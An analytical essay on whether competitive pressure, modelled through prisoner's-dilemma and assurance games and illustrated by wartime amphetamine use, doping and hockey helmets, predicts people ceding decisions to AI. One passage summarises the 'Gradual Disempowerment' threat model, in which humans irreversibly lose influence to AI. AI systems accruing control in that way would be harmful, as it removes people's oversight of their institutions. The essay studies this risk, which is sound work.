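# Competitive pressure to adopt cognitive enhancement and what it predicts about ceding decisions to AI

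## Why compare performance drugs with handing decisions to AI?

Soldiers, office workers and athletes have taken drugs to perform better, often knowing the drugs could harm them. One common explanation is that they did so partly because their rivals did, or might. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect similar competitive pressure to make people and organisations hand decisions to AI systems, including decisions they would rather keep. The comparison is useful only if competition does explain the drug cases and relying on an AI system resembles taking a drug in the ways that matter.

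During the Second World War, Miles Tripp flew as a bomb-aimer with No. 218 Squadron of Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF). After every briefing he could ask for one or two "wakey-wakey" pills, the crews' name for Benzedrine, a brand of amphetamine. The RAF banned the drug on operations from September 1939 but approved it in November 1942, mainly to keep crews awake on the long flight home. In *The Royal Air Force, Bomber Command and the use of Benzedrine Sulphate*, the historian Pugh (2016) drew on interviews and questionnaires with former aircrew and found that they decided for themselves whether to take it. One veteran took it on every trip, and others refused it altogether.

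Suppose that in 2026, managers at an American intelligence agency tell an analyst to work from an AI system's recommendations. Real managers are under pressure to do this. A presidential memo pushed national-security agencies to adopt AI faster and directed two of them to build "deep, proactive" relationships with leading AI companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*). The National Security Agency's cybersecurity chief expects AI to do work that now takes days or weeks "much faster" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). Relying on AI also carries risks. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report made with AI falsely warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and the report set military plans in motion (Lillis and Cohen,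 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, CNN).

Competition with the enemy puts pressure first on the air force and the agency, rather than directly on the bomb-aimer and the analyst. The air force then offers him a drug, while the agency instructs her to use an AI system. These aids also do different things. In 1942 Britain's Medical Research Council advised the army against giving Benzedrine to anyone "required to make important decisions", whereas the analyst's system is meant to shape such decisions.

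### Enhancement, doping and delegation

*Cognitive enhancement* here means the use of a drug or device by a healthy person to improve alertness, attention, memory or other mental performance. The definition depends on the user's purpose, so it includes drugs that barely work and drugs that only hold off a decline. In 1941 the psychologist Frederick Bartlett reviewed the evidence on Benzedrine for the RAF and concluded that the drug did not improve performance but helped to stop it from falling as people tired.

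Bostrom and Sandberg, in *Cognitive Enhancement*, define enhancement more broadly, as the "amplification or extension of core capacities of the mind" by improving internal or external information-processing systems. They add that computing has so far produced the most dramatic gains. An AI adviser counts as a cognitive enhancement under their definition, so the comparison with drugs holds by definition, whereas the narrower meaning leaves open whether the two behave alike.

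The *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (World Anti-Doping Agency, 2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, defines *doping* as the violation of one or more of eleven anti-doping rules. An athlete violates one of them if a laboratory finds a prohibited substance in a sample, whether or not the athlete meant to take it. Using a prohibited substance is a violation even if it doesn't improve performance. The same amphetamine tablet can therefore be doping for a cyclist and an approved aid for a bomb-aimer. Many doping drugs act on muscle or blood and have little to do with the mind, but they matter here because sport offers an unusually clear record of rivals deciding whether to take a risky aid.

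*Delegation* means letting an AI system make a decision, or routinely accepting its recommendation without independent judgment. Researchers on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence, tend to define it more formally. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) define it as assigning authority and responsibility as well as dividing up work, which raises the question of who is accountable for the outcome. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines it more narrowly as the transfer of authority to execute a task. In practice, users who hand over execution usually hand over some decisions too, because they give vague instructions and the agents have to fill in the rest.

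The formal definitions would miss an analyst who keeps full authority on paper but signs whatever the system proposes. The second half of the definition used here covers her case. Delegation is not new in her profession. In *AI and Expertise*, a counterintelligence analyst writing in a CIA journal under the pen name Martin describes all intelligence work as delegation, in which decision-makers hand their "senses and sense-making" to a service, partly for competitive advantage. Using AI adds a further step of delegation.

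### Four degrees of reliance

The simplest way to tell how much someone relies on an AI system is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. Suppose the analyst's system is assessing a suspicious ship's cargo.

| Degree | What the system does | If the analyst does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Lists evidence for and against the cargo being weapons parts | No assessment exists until she writes one |
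| Default recommendation | Drafts an assessment with the conclusion filled in | The draft waits for her approval |
| Decision with human veto | Schedules a warning to commanders, which she can stop | The warning goes out |
| Decision without review | Sends the warning and records it in a log | The warning goes out, and she had no chance to stop it |

Letting an AI decide is always delegation, whether a human can veto the decision or no one reviews it. Advice and default recommendations become delegation when the person stops judging for herself. That can happen without anyone choosing it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

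Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, offer a related scale with five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help, while an observer can only read activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. The scale describes how much an agent involves its user over a whole task, so it does not map neatly onto single decisions, but two of their points still apply. They treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, so a developer can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before every action. If that is right, better AI does not by itself explain why people hand over decisions, and competition could be part of the reason. They also warn that approvers may lose interest and approve without looking, in which case a default recommendation works much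 like a decision without review.

A single workflow can involve several degrees of handing decisions to AI. In *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026), an official at the US agency that handles security clearances says the agency is trying to have AI make "these little tiny decisions, and then bring that up to a human". That person may weigh the file carefully and still see only the information that the AI's earlier decisions passed on. How much this matters depends on the task. Tomašev and colleagues single out how easily someone can verify the result and whether anyone can undo it. Someone who notices a wrong label on a file can correct it, but nobody can undo a strike on the wrong ship.

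### The argument

The case for expecting people to cede decisions against their own preference has five steps:

1. Competition rewards those who adopt a performance aid.
2. Those who abstain lose ground to those who adopt.
3. The aid therefore spreads, even when people know its risks.
4. Delegation to AI has the same structure.
5. People and organisations will therefore cede decisions to AI even where they would rather keep them.

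Steps 1 and 2 are easy to confuse. An air gunner who takes a stimulant to stay awake on the way home is safer whether or not German crews take stimulants too, so the drug can benefit him without putting any other gunner at a disadvantage. A simple payoff model can separate that benefit from the kind that comes only from being ahead of someone else, in which case one person's adoption harms another.

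Step 3 also requires that whoever makes the choice sees the loss from abstaining as worse than the harm of the drug, and that no rule is strong enough to stop them. Where this holds, people face indirect coercion, meaning that nobody orders them to adopt but they fall behind those who do if they refuse. The airmen who flew without Benzedrine are slight evidence that a war between two air forces does not necessarily put each crew member in that position.

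Most of the dispute will probably be about step 4. A bomb-aimer who took a tablet still aimed the bombs, whereas an analyst who accepts a recommendation has let the system do part of her work. The harm may also fall on different people. A sleepless night after an operation mostly harmed the airman himself, while a false report about a ship endangers people who never chose to use the system.

Under step 5, a case supports the argument only when the people involved would keep the decision if they could trust their rivals to do the same. A firm that lets software reorder its stock because the software does it better and no one there wants the job does not meet this condition, since it had no wish to keep the decision.

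Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) take similar reasoning further in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They hypothesize that people gradually lose influence over their institutions as AI replaces them in the roles that gave them influence. They expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind those that cede control, and they argue that many such changes could reinforce one another and add up to an irreversible loss of influence.

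### Earlier comparisons between AI and performance drugs

Several writers have compared AI with performance drugs, for different purposes. *A Sports Analogy for Understanding Different Ways to Use AI* (Hofman, Goldstein and Rothschild, 2023), a *Harvard Business Review* article by three Microsoft researchers, is meant for people who design AI tools or set norms for their use. It places uses of AI on a spectrum from steroids to sneakers to a coach. A student who pastes a text into ChatGPT and hands in the resulting critique is using AI as a steroid, because the homework gets done but the student may never learn to write a critique. An analyst who has AI translate survey answers from 20 languages is using it as sneakers, and a trainee who practises on AI-generated questions is using it as a coach.

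Hofman and colleagues have some data to support the coaching end of the spectrum. In their randomised experiment, people who saw AI explanations while practising maths problems later did better on similar problems by themselves. They also point out a weakness in the analogy. Steroids, shoes and coaches are separate things in sport, but a small design change can move an AI tool from one category to another. For example, a spell checker teaches the writer something if it marks an error and shows the right spelling, but not if it silently corrects the error. Their account does not involve rivals. They consider the steroid bad because it harms the user's own later ability, so the article supports the idea that AI use can harm the individual user but does not address steps 1 to 3.

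Competition is central to the "AI doping" argument about students. *The AI Cheating Crisis* (Akbari, 2024), a column in *Education Week*, argues that when enough players can gain a lot by cheating, with little risk, the others feel forced to cheat too. The column quotes the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who said after admitting to doping that it had been "impossible to win the Tour de France without doping". It also cites a Study.com survey of 1,000 college-age students, in which 89 percent admitted using ChatGPT for homework and 72 percent thought campus networks should ban it.

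If the same students answered both questions, at least 61 percent had used the tool and also wanted it banned. A competitive trap would produce that pattern, but so would students using the tool for convenience and feeling guilty about it. Akbari cites no figures on whether their classmates' behaviour drove them to use it. Akbari wants supervised exams and, eventually, a body for education modelled on the World Anti-Doping Agency. Akbari has a commercial interest in the issue, having founded the exam-integrity company Rosalyn.ai, according to The Cheat Sheet's *AI is Our Steroid Cheating Crisis*, a newsletter post that praises the column.

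Raitner's essay *Aimphetamine* applies the comparison to the workplace, calling AI "the modern workplace's performance drug". Raitner describes employers who pay for AI tools, put up leaderboards of the heaviest users and tell hesitant staff to adapt or be replaced. The essay's most specific evidence is about dependence. Within three months, experienced doctors who had used an AI tool for colonoscopies became six percentage points less accurate on days when the tool was unavailable. From this Raitner argues for regulating AI like a powerful drug, with limits on its use by minors and at work. The leaderboards and ultimatums, if they are common, would be pressure from employers, but the essay has no data on whether employers apply it because they fear competition from other firms.

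These analogies suggest what to look for, but they are not evidence that competition causes delegation. Evidence has to be gathered separately for drugs and for AI.

### What a historical analogy can and cannot show

A well-documented case can show that a mechanism exists. If athletes feared a drug but took it because they expected rivals to, then the move from step 2 to step 3 has happened at least once. A good record also shows the conditions at the time, such as whether users could see what rivals were doing, how well the drug worked, and whether anyone could enforce a ban. Researchers can then check for the same conditions among analysts, firms and armed forces that use AI. Cases of restraint are equally informative. If competitors could have taken a drug but mostly didn't, rivalry alone was not enough, and the details may show what was missing.

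No collection of such cases can show how often the mechanism will recur. The cases are not a random sample, since drugs that spread widely or caused a scandal leave more records than drugs that a few people tried and dropped. Even within a famous case, the rate of use can be unknown. Britain bought an estimated 72 million amphetamine tablets for its armed forces during the war, yet Pugh could find no figures for how many the RAF used. Without knowing whether most soldiers took stimulants, we can't use their behavior to forecast that most firms will delegate decisions to AI.

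Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could compete with people across nearly all mental work, whereas earlier technologies either made people more efficient or took over narrow tasks, leaving them free to move to other work. On this view, stimulants belong with the earlier technologies because the person taking them still does the work. If this argument is right, the drug cases are a better guide to the early stages of delegation, when a person still chooses whether to rely on AI, than to how far delegation could go.

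## When does competition make people adopt an aid they would rather avoid?

In 1969, after a hockey stick injured the brain of Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins, *Newsweek* reported why players would still not choose to wear helmets. One player called it foolish not to wear a helmet but said he didn't "because the other guys don't". He added that "nobody would mind" if the league made everyone wear one. The economist Thomas Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) used the story to introduce a study of either-or choices that affect how well other people do. According to a 2005 column in the Taipei Times, players left to themselves skate without helmets but almost always favour a helmet rule in secret votes.

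Many of the players *Newsweek* described believed that wearing a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. If they were right, skating bareheaded was much like taking a performance drug, because it gave a player an edge over opponents who wore helmets, at the risk of a head injury. Once everyone skated bareheaded, nobody had that edge, but they all still risked injury.

Economists call something a *positional good* if its value depends on how much of it other people have. Fred Hirsch coined the term in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). *Progress on Tiptoe* (1977), a review of the book in The Harvard Crimson, describes a man at the circus who stands on tiptoe for a better view but loses his advantage when everyone else soon does the same.

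Most goods are positional only to some degree. *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (Frank, 2005) illustrates this with two thought experiments. Most people say they would rather have a 3,000-square-foot house among 2,000-square-foot houses than a 4,000-square-foot house among 6,000-square-foot ones. But most would rather have four weeks of holiday while others get six than two weeks while others get one. People therefore overspend on houses and end up with too little leisure, much as rival nations overspend on weapons. This race occurs because people care more about having a bigger house than their neighbours than about having more leisure than them. If they cared equally about both, the two concerns would cancel out. For drugs to set off a similar race, users must care more about outperforming their rivals than about being healthier or better rested than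 those rivals.

### A two-player model

Suppose two clerks, Anna and Ben, are competing for one promotion, and each can take a stimulant in order to work late. The stimulant has three effects:

- The shared gain, *g*, is the benefit that remains when both take it, such as getting more work done.
- The rank gain, *r*, is the benefit of being ahead of the other, here a better chance of promotion.
- The private cost, *c*, is what the drug does to the person who takes it, such as lost sleep or a risk to the heart.

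If neither takes the stimulant, each gets 0. If only Anna takes it, she gets *g* + *r* − *c*, and Ben gets −*r* because her better chance of promotion comes at his expense. If both take it, neither is ahead, so each gets *g* − *c*. The table gives Anna's payoff first and Ben's second.

| | Ben abstains | Ben uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna abstains** | 0, 0 | −*r*, *g* + *r* − *c* |
| **Anna uses** | *g* + *r* − *c*, −*r* | *g* − *c*, *g* − *c* |

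If Ben abstains, Anna gets *g* + *r* − *c* by using and 0 by abstaining, so using is better when *c* < *g* + *r*. If Ben uses, she gets *g* − *c* by using and −*r* by abstaining, so using is again better when *c* < *g* + *r*. Anna therefore doesn't need to guess what Ben will do. Ben faces the same choice, so both use when *c* < *g* + *r*.

Each of them then gets *g* − *c*, which is less than the 0 they would get by both abstaining if *c* > *g*. Competition therefore makes both adopt an aid that leaves both worse off when

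*g* < *c* < *g* + *r*.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person has a best choice whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both chose the opposite. Three sets of numbers, in arbitrary points, show when it arises.

| | *g* | *r* | *c* | Lone user | Rival who abstains | Each, if both use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful race | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | −4 | −2 | Both use and both lose |
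| No race | 1 | 4 | 6 | −1 | −4 | −5 | Both abstain |
| Beneficial adoption | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | −4 | 1 | Both use and both gain |

In the harmful race, Anna gains 2 by using the drug if Ben abstains. If Ben uses it, she loses 2 by using it too and 4 by abstaining, so she uses it. When the private cost rises to 6, she does better by abstaining whatever Ben does, even though being ahead is worth as much as before. Rivalry and a working drug are therefore not enough to produce a race. When the shared gain is 4, both clerks take the drug and are glad that they both did.

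The rank gain affects what people do but cancels out of their combined payoff. If only Anna uses the drug, her payoff and Ben's add up to *g* − *c*, because what she gains in rank he loses. A bigger rank gain can therefore make people accept more harm without making the drug any more useful to them as a group. If it rose from 4 to 10, the clerks would accept any private cost below 11 for a shared gain that is still only 1.

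Philosophers have used the same structure to discuss enhancement. In *Enhancement and Equality* (Bognar 2012), two couples decide whether to use a gene therapy that would make their children taller. Each couple gets 1 if both refrain and 0 if both enhance. If only one couple enhances, it gets 2 and the other gets −1. If we subtract 1 from every payoff, so that both refraining counts as 0, this is the clerks' game with a rank gain of 2 and a private cost that exceeds the shared gain by 1. Bognar intends the numbers only to rank the outcomes. In his account, the couples first pay for the therapy to get ahead but, as it spreads, pay for it to avoid falling behind.

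The claim that both players lose depends on the drug working equally well for both. In *Would relaxation of the anti-doping rule lead to Red Queen effects?*, Kayser and de Block (2020) object that it rarely does. When 742 sedentary people followed the same 20-week training programme, their aerobic capacity rose by 19 percent on average, but about one in twenty improved by less than 5 percent and a similar share by around 40 percent. Kayser and de Block expect responses to doping drugs to vary too, in which case universal doping would change the rankings and some athletes would benefit.

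The objection is correct, and the model can account for it. Suppose the stimulant is worth 6 in rank to Anna and 3 to Ben, with *g* = 1 and *c* = 3 as before. Using is still the better choice for each. When both use, Anna gains 3 in rank and Ben loses 3, so she ends up with +1 and he ends up with −5. Their combined loss is 4, the same as in the harmful race. The politics change, however, because Anna now has a reason to oppose a ban.

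### Believing in a drug that does not work

People act on their beliefs about *g*, *r* and *c*. Suppose the stimulant only keeps the clerks awake at night, so its true shared gain and rank gain are both 0 and its private cost is 3. If both clerks believe the values are those of the harmful race, both take it and each ends up with −3, which is worse than if the drug had worked.

Experience may not correct the mistake. When everyone takes the drug, whoever gets promoted will have taken it, which can look like evidence that it helps. Fear of being the only one without it also discourages people from quitting to find out whether it does. Sport may offer examples. Kayser and de Block say that for many substances on the World Anti-Doping Agency's prohibited list, there is no good evidence that they improve performance or cause harm, and they warn that athletes may risk their health on drugs that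 don't help them.

Mistakes can also prevent a race. If the clerks overestimate the drug's private downside as 6, they will abstain from a drug that would otherwise have trapped them. Low use therefore does not prove that the rank gain was small, because potential users may have doubted that the drug worked or feared it too much.

### How large does a penalty have to be?

A ban changes the choice by adding an expected penalty to the private cost. If a user faces a probability *q* of getting caught and a penalty *F*, the expected penalty is *qF*. To deter use, it has to exceed the net benefit of using:

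*qF* > *g* + *r* − *c*.

In the harmful race, the right-hand side is 2. If testers catch 5 percent of users, the penalty must be more than 40, ten times what being ahead is worth. If they catch half, any penalty above 4 is enough. In sport, Kayser and de Block cite positive tests in 1 to 2 percent of elite athletes and indirect evidence that at least ten times as many dope, so the real detection rate is probably much closer to 5 percent than to half.

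Bigger prizes also require bigger penalties. If the rank gain is 10 instead of 4, the expected penalty has to exceed 8, and at 5 percent detection the penalty itself has to exceed 160. A career ban may be about the largest penalty a sport can impose, so if deterrence requires more than that, only better detection will deter use. The calculation also assumes that people weigh small risks of large penalties accurately, but an athlete who feels sure of not getting caught behaves as if *q* were zero.

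In this situation, a rule can benefit the people it restricts. Farnam Street reproduces a passage from Frank's book *The Darwin Economy* that compares helmet rules to arms-control agreements. Countries sign these agreements in order to give up the freedom to decide how much to spend on bombs.

Schelling points out that a rule can also change the payoffs. When asked why hockey players went without helmets, the star Bobby Hull cited vanity. A player who chooses to wear a helmet may look timid, but nobody thinks a baseball batter is timid for wearing the helmet his league requires. Similarly, where refusing a drug looks like a lack of commitment, a rule against the drug could remove that stigma.

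People can benefit from holding back together even if some others don't join them. Schelling asks how many have to hold back before they do better than if nobody did. Suppose many clerks compete, and each clerk who abstains from an aid loses 4 multiplied by the share of clerks who use it. If everyone uses the aid, each gets −2. If more than half agree to abstain, each abstainer loses less than 2, so the members of the agreement do better than if everyone used the aid. The agreement is still fragile, because the remaining users do better than the members, and any member would gain 2 by quietly using the aid.

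### When reassurance is enough

So far, we have assumed that being ahead helps a person exactly as much as being behind hurts them. This fits a contest for a single prize, but in other settings people may care much more about avoiding last place than about coming first. For example, a clerk may gain little from getting slightly more done than her colleagues, but she loses her job if she gets the least done.

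Suppose a clerk loses 4 by falling behind but gains only 1 by getting ahead, with *g* = 1 and *c* = 3. If Ben abstains, Anna gets 1 + 1 − 3 = −1 by using the aid and 0 by abstaining, so she abstains. If Ben uses it, she gets −2 by using it and −4 by abstaining, so she uses it. Her best choice now depends on his. "All abstain" and "all use" are both stable, since nobody gains by being the only one to switch, and both clerks prefer "all abstain".

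This is an *assurance game*. Neither clerk wants to cheat, so they need no penalty if each is confident enough that the other will abstain. In this example, Anna should abstain if she thinks the chance that Ben will use the aid is below one in three. Schelling writes that communication alone may be enough in such cases, if people have not already settled on the worse outcome. Once they have, everyone may wait for the others to move first, and enough of them have to switch together.

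Reassurance has to be credible, which is harder when people can't see what others have chosen. Anyone can see who is wearing a helmet, but not whether a clerk took a tablet at home. Schelling makes this point about guns, which someone may want to carry only if others do. If people conceal their guns, nobody can tell how many others are armed. He suggests that reliable weapons checks could help even where a ban is impossible. In an assurance game, a drug test could similarly show clean competitors that their rivals are clean.

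The difference between the two games affects how to interpret people's explanations of their choices. In the prisoner's dilemma above, Anna takes the drug whether or not Ben does, so his use is not her reason. If someone accurately says "I only did it because they did", they are describing an assurance game. The hockey player's explanation that he skated bareheaded "because the other guys don't" fits this version better. Frank, by contrast, treats the players as needing a mandate and dismisses a locker-room sign about injuries as too weak. A sign would indeed do little in either game, because it doesn't assure any player that the others will wear helmets. But in an assurance game, the team might solve the problem by publicly promising to wear helmets from the next match.

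### Harm to people outside the contest

Sometimes both rivals are right to want the aid, but other people bear the harm. Suppose two haulage drivers use a stimulant that lets them drive longer hours but makes them more likely to injure someone else. Let *g* = 4 and *c* = 3, with an outside cost *e* of 2 for each user. When both use it, each driver gains 1. Other road users lose 2 per driver, so the net loss to society is 1 per driver.

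Neither an agreement between the drivers nor reassurance will fix this, because both drivers prefer the outcome in which both use the aid. Pressure for restraint has to come from the people who are harmed or from a government acting for them. Those people may be numerous and badly organised, while the drivers are few and know what they stand to lose.

One option is to tax the aid. Bostrom (2003), in *Human Genetic Enhancements*, suggests that in a simplified world society would tax enhancements that harm others and subsidise those that benefit others, although in practice even the net size of these effects can be hard to measure. In the model, the tax may need to cover more than the outside cost. With *r* = 4, a tax of 2 to cover that cost raises each driver's cost from 3 to 5, which is still below *g* + *r* = 8, so both still use the aid. The tax also has to cover the 4 points that each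 user takes from the rival. A tax of *r* + *e* = 6 raises each driver's cost to 9, and both stop.

Bognar analyses a second game in which widespread enhancement has a social cost that falls on people who enhance when their opponents do too. If this cost is high enough, each person wants to enhance only if the other refrains. In a society made up of many such pairings, some people enhance and others don't. In his example, half the population enhances when the social cost is 2, and a quarter would when it is 4. Bognar expects the better-off to be the ones who enhance, since they can better bear the risk, so this kind of contest also increases inequality. Even where nobody enforces a rule against a drug, it may therefore have spread to only some competitors because it would harm its users more if everyone took it.

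### Selection, orders and indirect coercion

An aid can also spread without anyone deciding to adopt it in response to rivals. In a hypothetical profession, 10 percent of people use a stimulant. Each season, 80 percent of users and 60 percent of non-users keep their jobs, and newcomers copy the people who remain. After one season, the remaining users make up 8 percent of the original workforce and the remaining non-users 54 percent, so about 13 percent of survivors, and then of newcomers, are users. The ratio of users to non-users grows by a third every season, so users make up about 53 percent of the profession after eight seasons and about 92 percent after sixteen.

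Nobody has to know that the drug helps for this to happen. The result depends as much on newcomers copying the survivors as on the difference in survival. If 10 percent of newcomers used the drug every season regardless of what the survivors did, the share of users would level off at about 18 percent.

Harm that arrives too late to affect who stays also has no effect on selection. A drug that ruins people's health ten years after they retire spreads just as fast as a harmless one with the same effect on job survival. Kayser and de Block mention a similar case from biology, the Irish elk, whose males competed for females with antlers that evolved to a span of up to 3.6 metres and may have helped drive the species to extinction.

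In a workplace, selection can look much like indirect coercion, where people adopt an aid to avoid falling behind. Bostrom and Sandberg report a suggestion that many people would prefer airlines and hospitals whose staff take alertness-enhancing drugs. If so, a pilot who starts taking the drug to stay employable has changed their behaviour under indirect coercion. If airlines instead employ more pilots who already take it, that is selection, which can change the mix of people without any individual changing their behaviour.

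Being ordered to use an enhancement is different from feeling pressure to compete. In *Towards responsible use of cognitive-enhancing drugs by the healthy*, the best-known discussion of coercion in this literature, Greely, Sahakian, Harris and colleagues (2008) ask whether schools and employers should be allowed to require enhancement. They also ask whether the need to compete with enhanced classmates and colleagues could coerce people even if requirements were not allowed. They note that American soldiers must by law take medication if ordered to for the sake of their military performance.

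In the model, an order adds a penalty for abstaining. In the case with no race, the private cost is 6 and both clerks abstain. If their employer penalizes each of them more than 1 point for refusing, both will take the stimulant, even though rivalry between them was too weak to make them do so. The employer may be giving the order because of competition from other firms, but we can't tell from the clerks' use of the drug whether they felt pressure from each other.

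Greely and colleagues would prohibit direct coercion except in specific occupations where it brings large gains in safety. An example might be requiring surgeons to take an extremely safe drug that saved more patients. They would also discourage indirect coercion, though they recognise that this can conflict with fairness. Giving every exam candidate free access to a drug would make the exam fairer between rich and poor, but it would put more pressure on candidates who would rather not take it. They broadly favour letting competent adults use enhancers, and two of them disclosed consulting work for pharmaceutical companies.

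Indirect coercion does not always make people worse off overall. Bostrom and Sandberg compare enhancement to literacy, which modern societies impose through compulsory schooling and the severe disadvantages of being unable to read. Few people object, because literacy is so useful. In the beneficial case above, Ben still loses 4 if he abstains while Anna uses the aid, so he is under just as much pressure as in the harmful race, but here he is better off having the aid.

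That result can hide losses to individuals. Suppose most clerks have a private cost of 3 and gain 1 when everyone takes the drug, but one clerk has a heart condition that raises his cost to 7. He loses 4 if he abstains while his rivals take the drug and 3 if he takes it too, so he takes it. A survey of average outcomes would still show a benefit to the staff.

### What if the shared gains are large?

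The strongest objection to treating cognitive enhancement as a harmful race is that thinking better is usually worth something in itself. Bostrom compares three kinds of enhancement. Height is almost purely positional, since nobody would be better off if everyone grew two inches. Better health benefits a person without making others worse off, and may protect others from infection. Intelligence is mixed. A cleverer person may take a job that someone else would have had, but most people would like to be a bit cleverer even if it did nothing for their standing. *The Ethics of Genetic Enhancement* calls goods like a healthy heart "all-purpose" because their value does not depend on who else has them.

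Bostrom and Sandberg conclude that most cognitive functions are not purely positional. A good memory is valuable even if everyone has one, and a society of more creative people would solve more of its problems. Greely and colleagues likewise say that cognitive enhancement, unlike doping in sport, is often not zero-sum. The philosopher Allen Buchanan goes further and argues that many enhancements become more valuable as more people have them, since large numbers of enhanced people could do things together that a few could not. In the model, the shared gain would then grow with use. If it is 1 for a lone user and 4 when everyone uses the drug, a drug with a private cost of 3 looks like a trap to the first users but benefits everyone once all use it.

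These arguments show that a race need not be harmful, but it can still be harmful when the shared gain is large. Let *g* = 4, *r* = 4 and *c* = 6. A lone user gets 2 and the rival gets −4, but if both use the aid, each gets −2, as in the original race. Bognar writes that enhancement can be collectively self-defeating "even if its good is not purely positional". He accepts that Buchanan's effects may be real but says that the positional effects could still outweigh them. Nobody can settle whether they do before knowing what a technology does.

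To show that a drug traps its users, then, we have to show that its drawbacks for each user outweigh its shared gain. Ordinary drug trials don't measure this. A trial can show that people on a stimulant score higher on a test, but the value of a higher score depends on how the score is used. If only a fixed percentage of candidates can pass an exam, a higher score mostly moves one person ahead of another. Greely and colleagues ask whether a drug improves learning or only temporarily boosts exam performance. Lasting knowledge would count towards the shared gain, at least where people go on to use it.

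It also matters how long the benefit lasts before people need a newer aid to keep up. *Enhancement and obsolescence* says the danger of an "enhanced rat race" depends on the pace of progress, whether people can update their enhancements, and how far the benefits are positional. If each new stimulant has the same values as the one in the harmful race, each leaves the clerks another 2 points worse off.

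A more direct test is to ask competitors whether they would support a rule that bound all of them. They should support a rule against a drug, even while using it, if its drawbacks for each user outweigh the benefits they all share, and oppose the rule if the benefits are larger. The hockey players' secret ballots were such a test, and they are good evidence that players wanted out of the situation, but they can't show whether the players needed enforcement or only reassurance. Such a vote also reflects people's beliefs about a drug rather than its actual effects, and it leaves out people who are harmed but don't compete.

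Kayser and de Block doubt that game theory predicts how athletes behave. They cite research on doping in which many factors besides rational calculation influence the decision, and they quote the game theorist Ariel Rubinstein's remark that most situations allow several analyses with contradictory predictions. The helmet story supports his remark, since it fits two different games. The model is therefore safer for sorting cases than for predicting behavior. To sort a real case, one needs to know what users thought the drug did, whether they would have stopped if their rivals had, who bore the harm, and whether anyone had ordered them to take it.

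## Did rivalry make armed forces give stimulants to soldiers?

German, British and Japanese forces all used amphetamines during the Second World War, and rivalry could have driven their use in two ways. An armed force might adopt a stimulant because it learns that the enemy has one, much as hockey players went without helmets because others did. Or it might want an edge in the fighting whatever the enemy takes, like the clerks in the prisoner's dilemma. If armed forces were copying the enemy, the dates and letters of the time should show it. A general wish for an edge is harder to detect, because a commander who only wants tired crews to get home alive would hand out the same tablets. It therefore helps to look for people who took stimulants when they had no opponent to beat.

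### Germany and Pervitin

The German company Temmler-Werke began selling methamphetamine, a close chemical relative of amphetamine, under the name Pervitin in the winter of 1937–38. In 1939 the army physiologist Otto Ranke tested it on students at the military medical academy in Berlin. According to an article in Psychiatric Times, the army's researchers never told many of their subjects what they were taking. The researchers stopped the first experiments early because students complained of heart palpitations. Other students stole some of the drug to prepare for exams.

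The army went ahead anyway, and in April 1940 it issued a decree telling its medical officers how to use stimulants. Between April and July, Temmler supplied the army and air force with 35 million tablets. Commanders in the field often called the results "extraordinary". Germany invaded Norway and France in the same months. The writer Norman Ohler emphasized the connection in *Der totale Rausch* (2015), published in English as *Blitzed*, where one chapter title equates the blitzkrieg with methamphetamine.

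Academic historians have been much more sceptical. A historian of medicine who reviewed the book wrote that Ohler "stakes too much on sensationalism". The German High Command never ordered doctors to give Pervitin to troops en masse, because it recognised that the drug affected men differently. After some officers used it to stay up for parties and several men had heart attacks, medical officers were warned to prescribe it carefully. The 35 million tablets were delivered, but nobody knows how many the troops swallowed. Germany had roughly three million men in the western campaign, so the deliveries come to about a dozen tablets each over four months, which is enough for a few hard nights per man but not enough to keep an army permanently drugged.

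The German government restricted Pervitin under its opium law in mid-1941, around the time it invaded the Soviet Union. It would hardly have done so then if it had seen the drug as decisive. Military use continued, however. The historian Peter Steinkamp found reports of officers on the eastern front giving Pervitin to exhausted men on the march.

Germany adopted the drug before its opponents did, so it was not copying them. Its commanders may well have wanted an edge, but German civilians, who were not fighting anyone, were taking the same drug. Doctors fairly commonly prescribed Pervitin to office employees, workers and housewives, and shops sold a praline that contained 14 mg of it, more than twice the recommended daily maximum. The historians Stephen Snelders and Toine Pieters conclude that people had their own reasons for taking it, such as tiredness or a lack of confidence, and that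 the authorities were not doping them. To a large extent, the army took up a product that was already popular.

### The RAF's ban and its reversal

The British case is better documented, because Pugh traced it through Air Ministry and War Cabinet files. On 30 August 1939, two days before Germany invaded Poland, RAF planner Robert Saundby asked the medical branch for a "harmless stimulant" that would let crews work for an abnormally long time without rest. The RAF was therefore interested in stimulants before any news of German use. The medical staff replied that Benzedrine was probably the most powerful drug for the purpose but warned that people reacted to it differently. The RAF's ban followed within a month.

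News of Pervitin reached Britain in the summer of 1940 and brought the subject to the War Cabinet. In September its Chiefs of Staff Committee supported a Medical Research Council report that favoured Benzedrine, but only in emergencies. The RAF then ordered more tests and kept its ban for another two years. Approval should have come sooner if fear of falling behind the Germans had decided the matter.

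Knowing that the enemy used stimulants may even have made the British more reluctant to accept them. British newspapers called German soldiers "drugged" and "doped" to show how immoral the enemy was. Saundby had worried from the start that the word "drug" could serve enemy propaganda. In September 1940, when German use was already known, Edward Mellanby, head of the Medical Research Council, wrote that "we should have to think twice before we recommended drugging troops".

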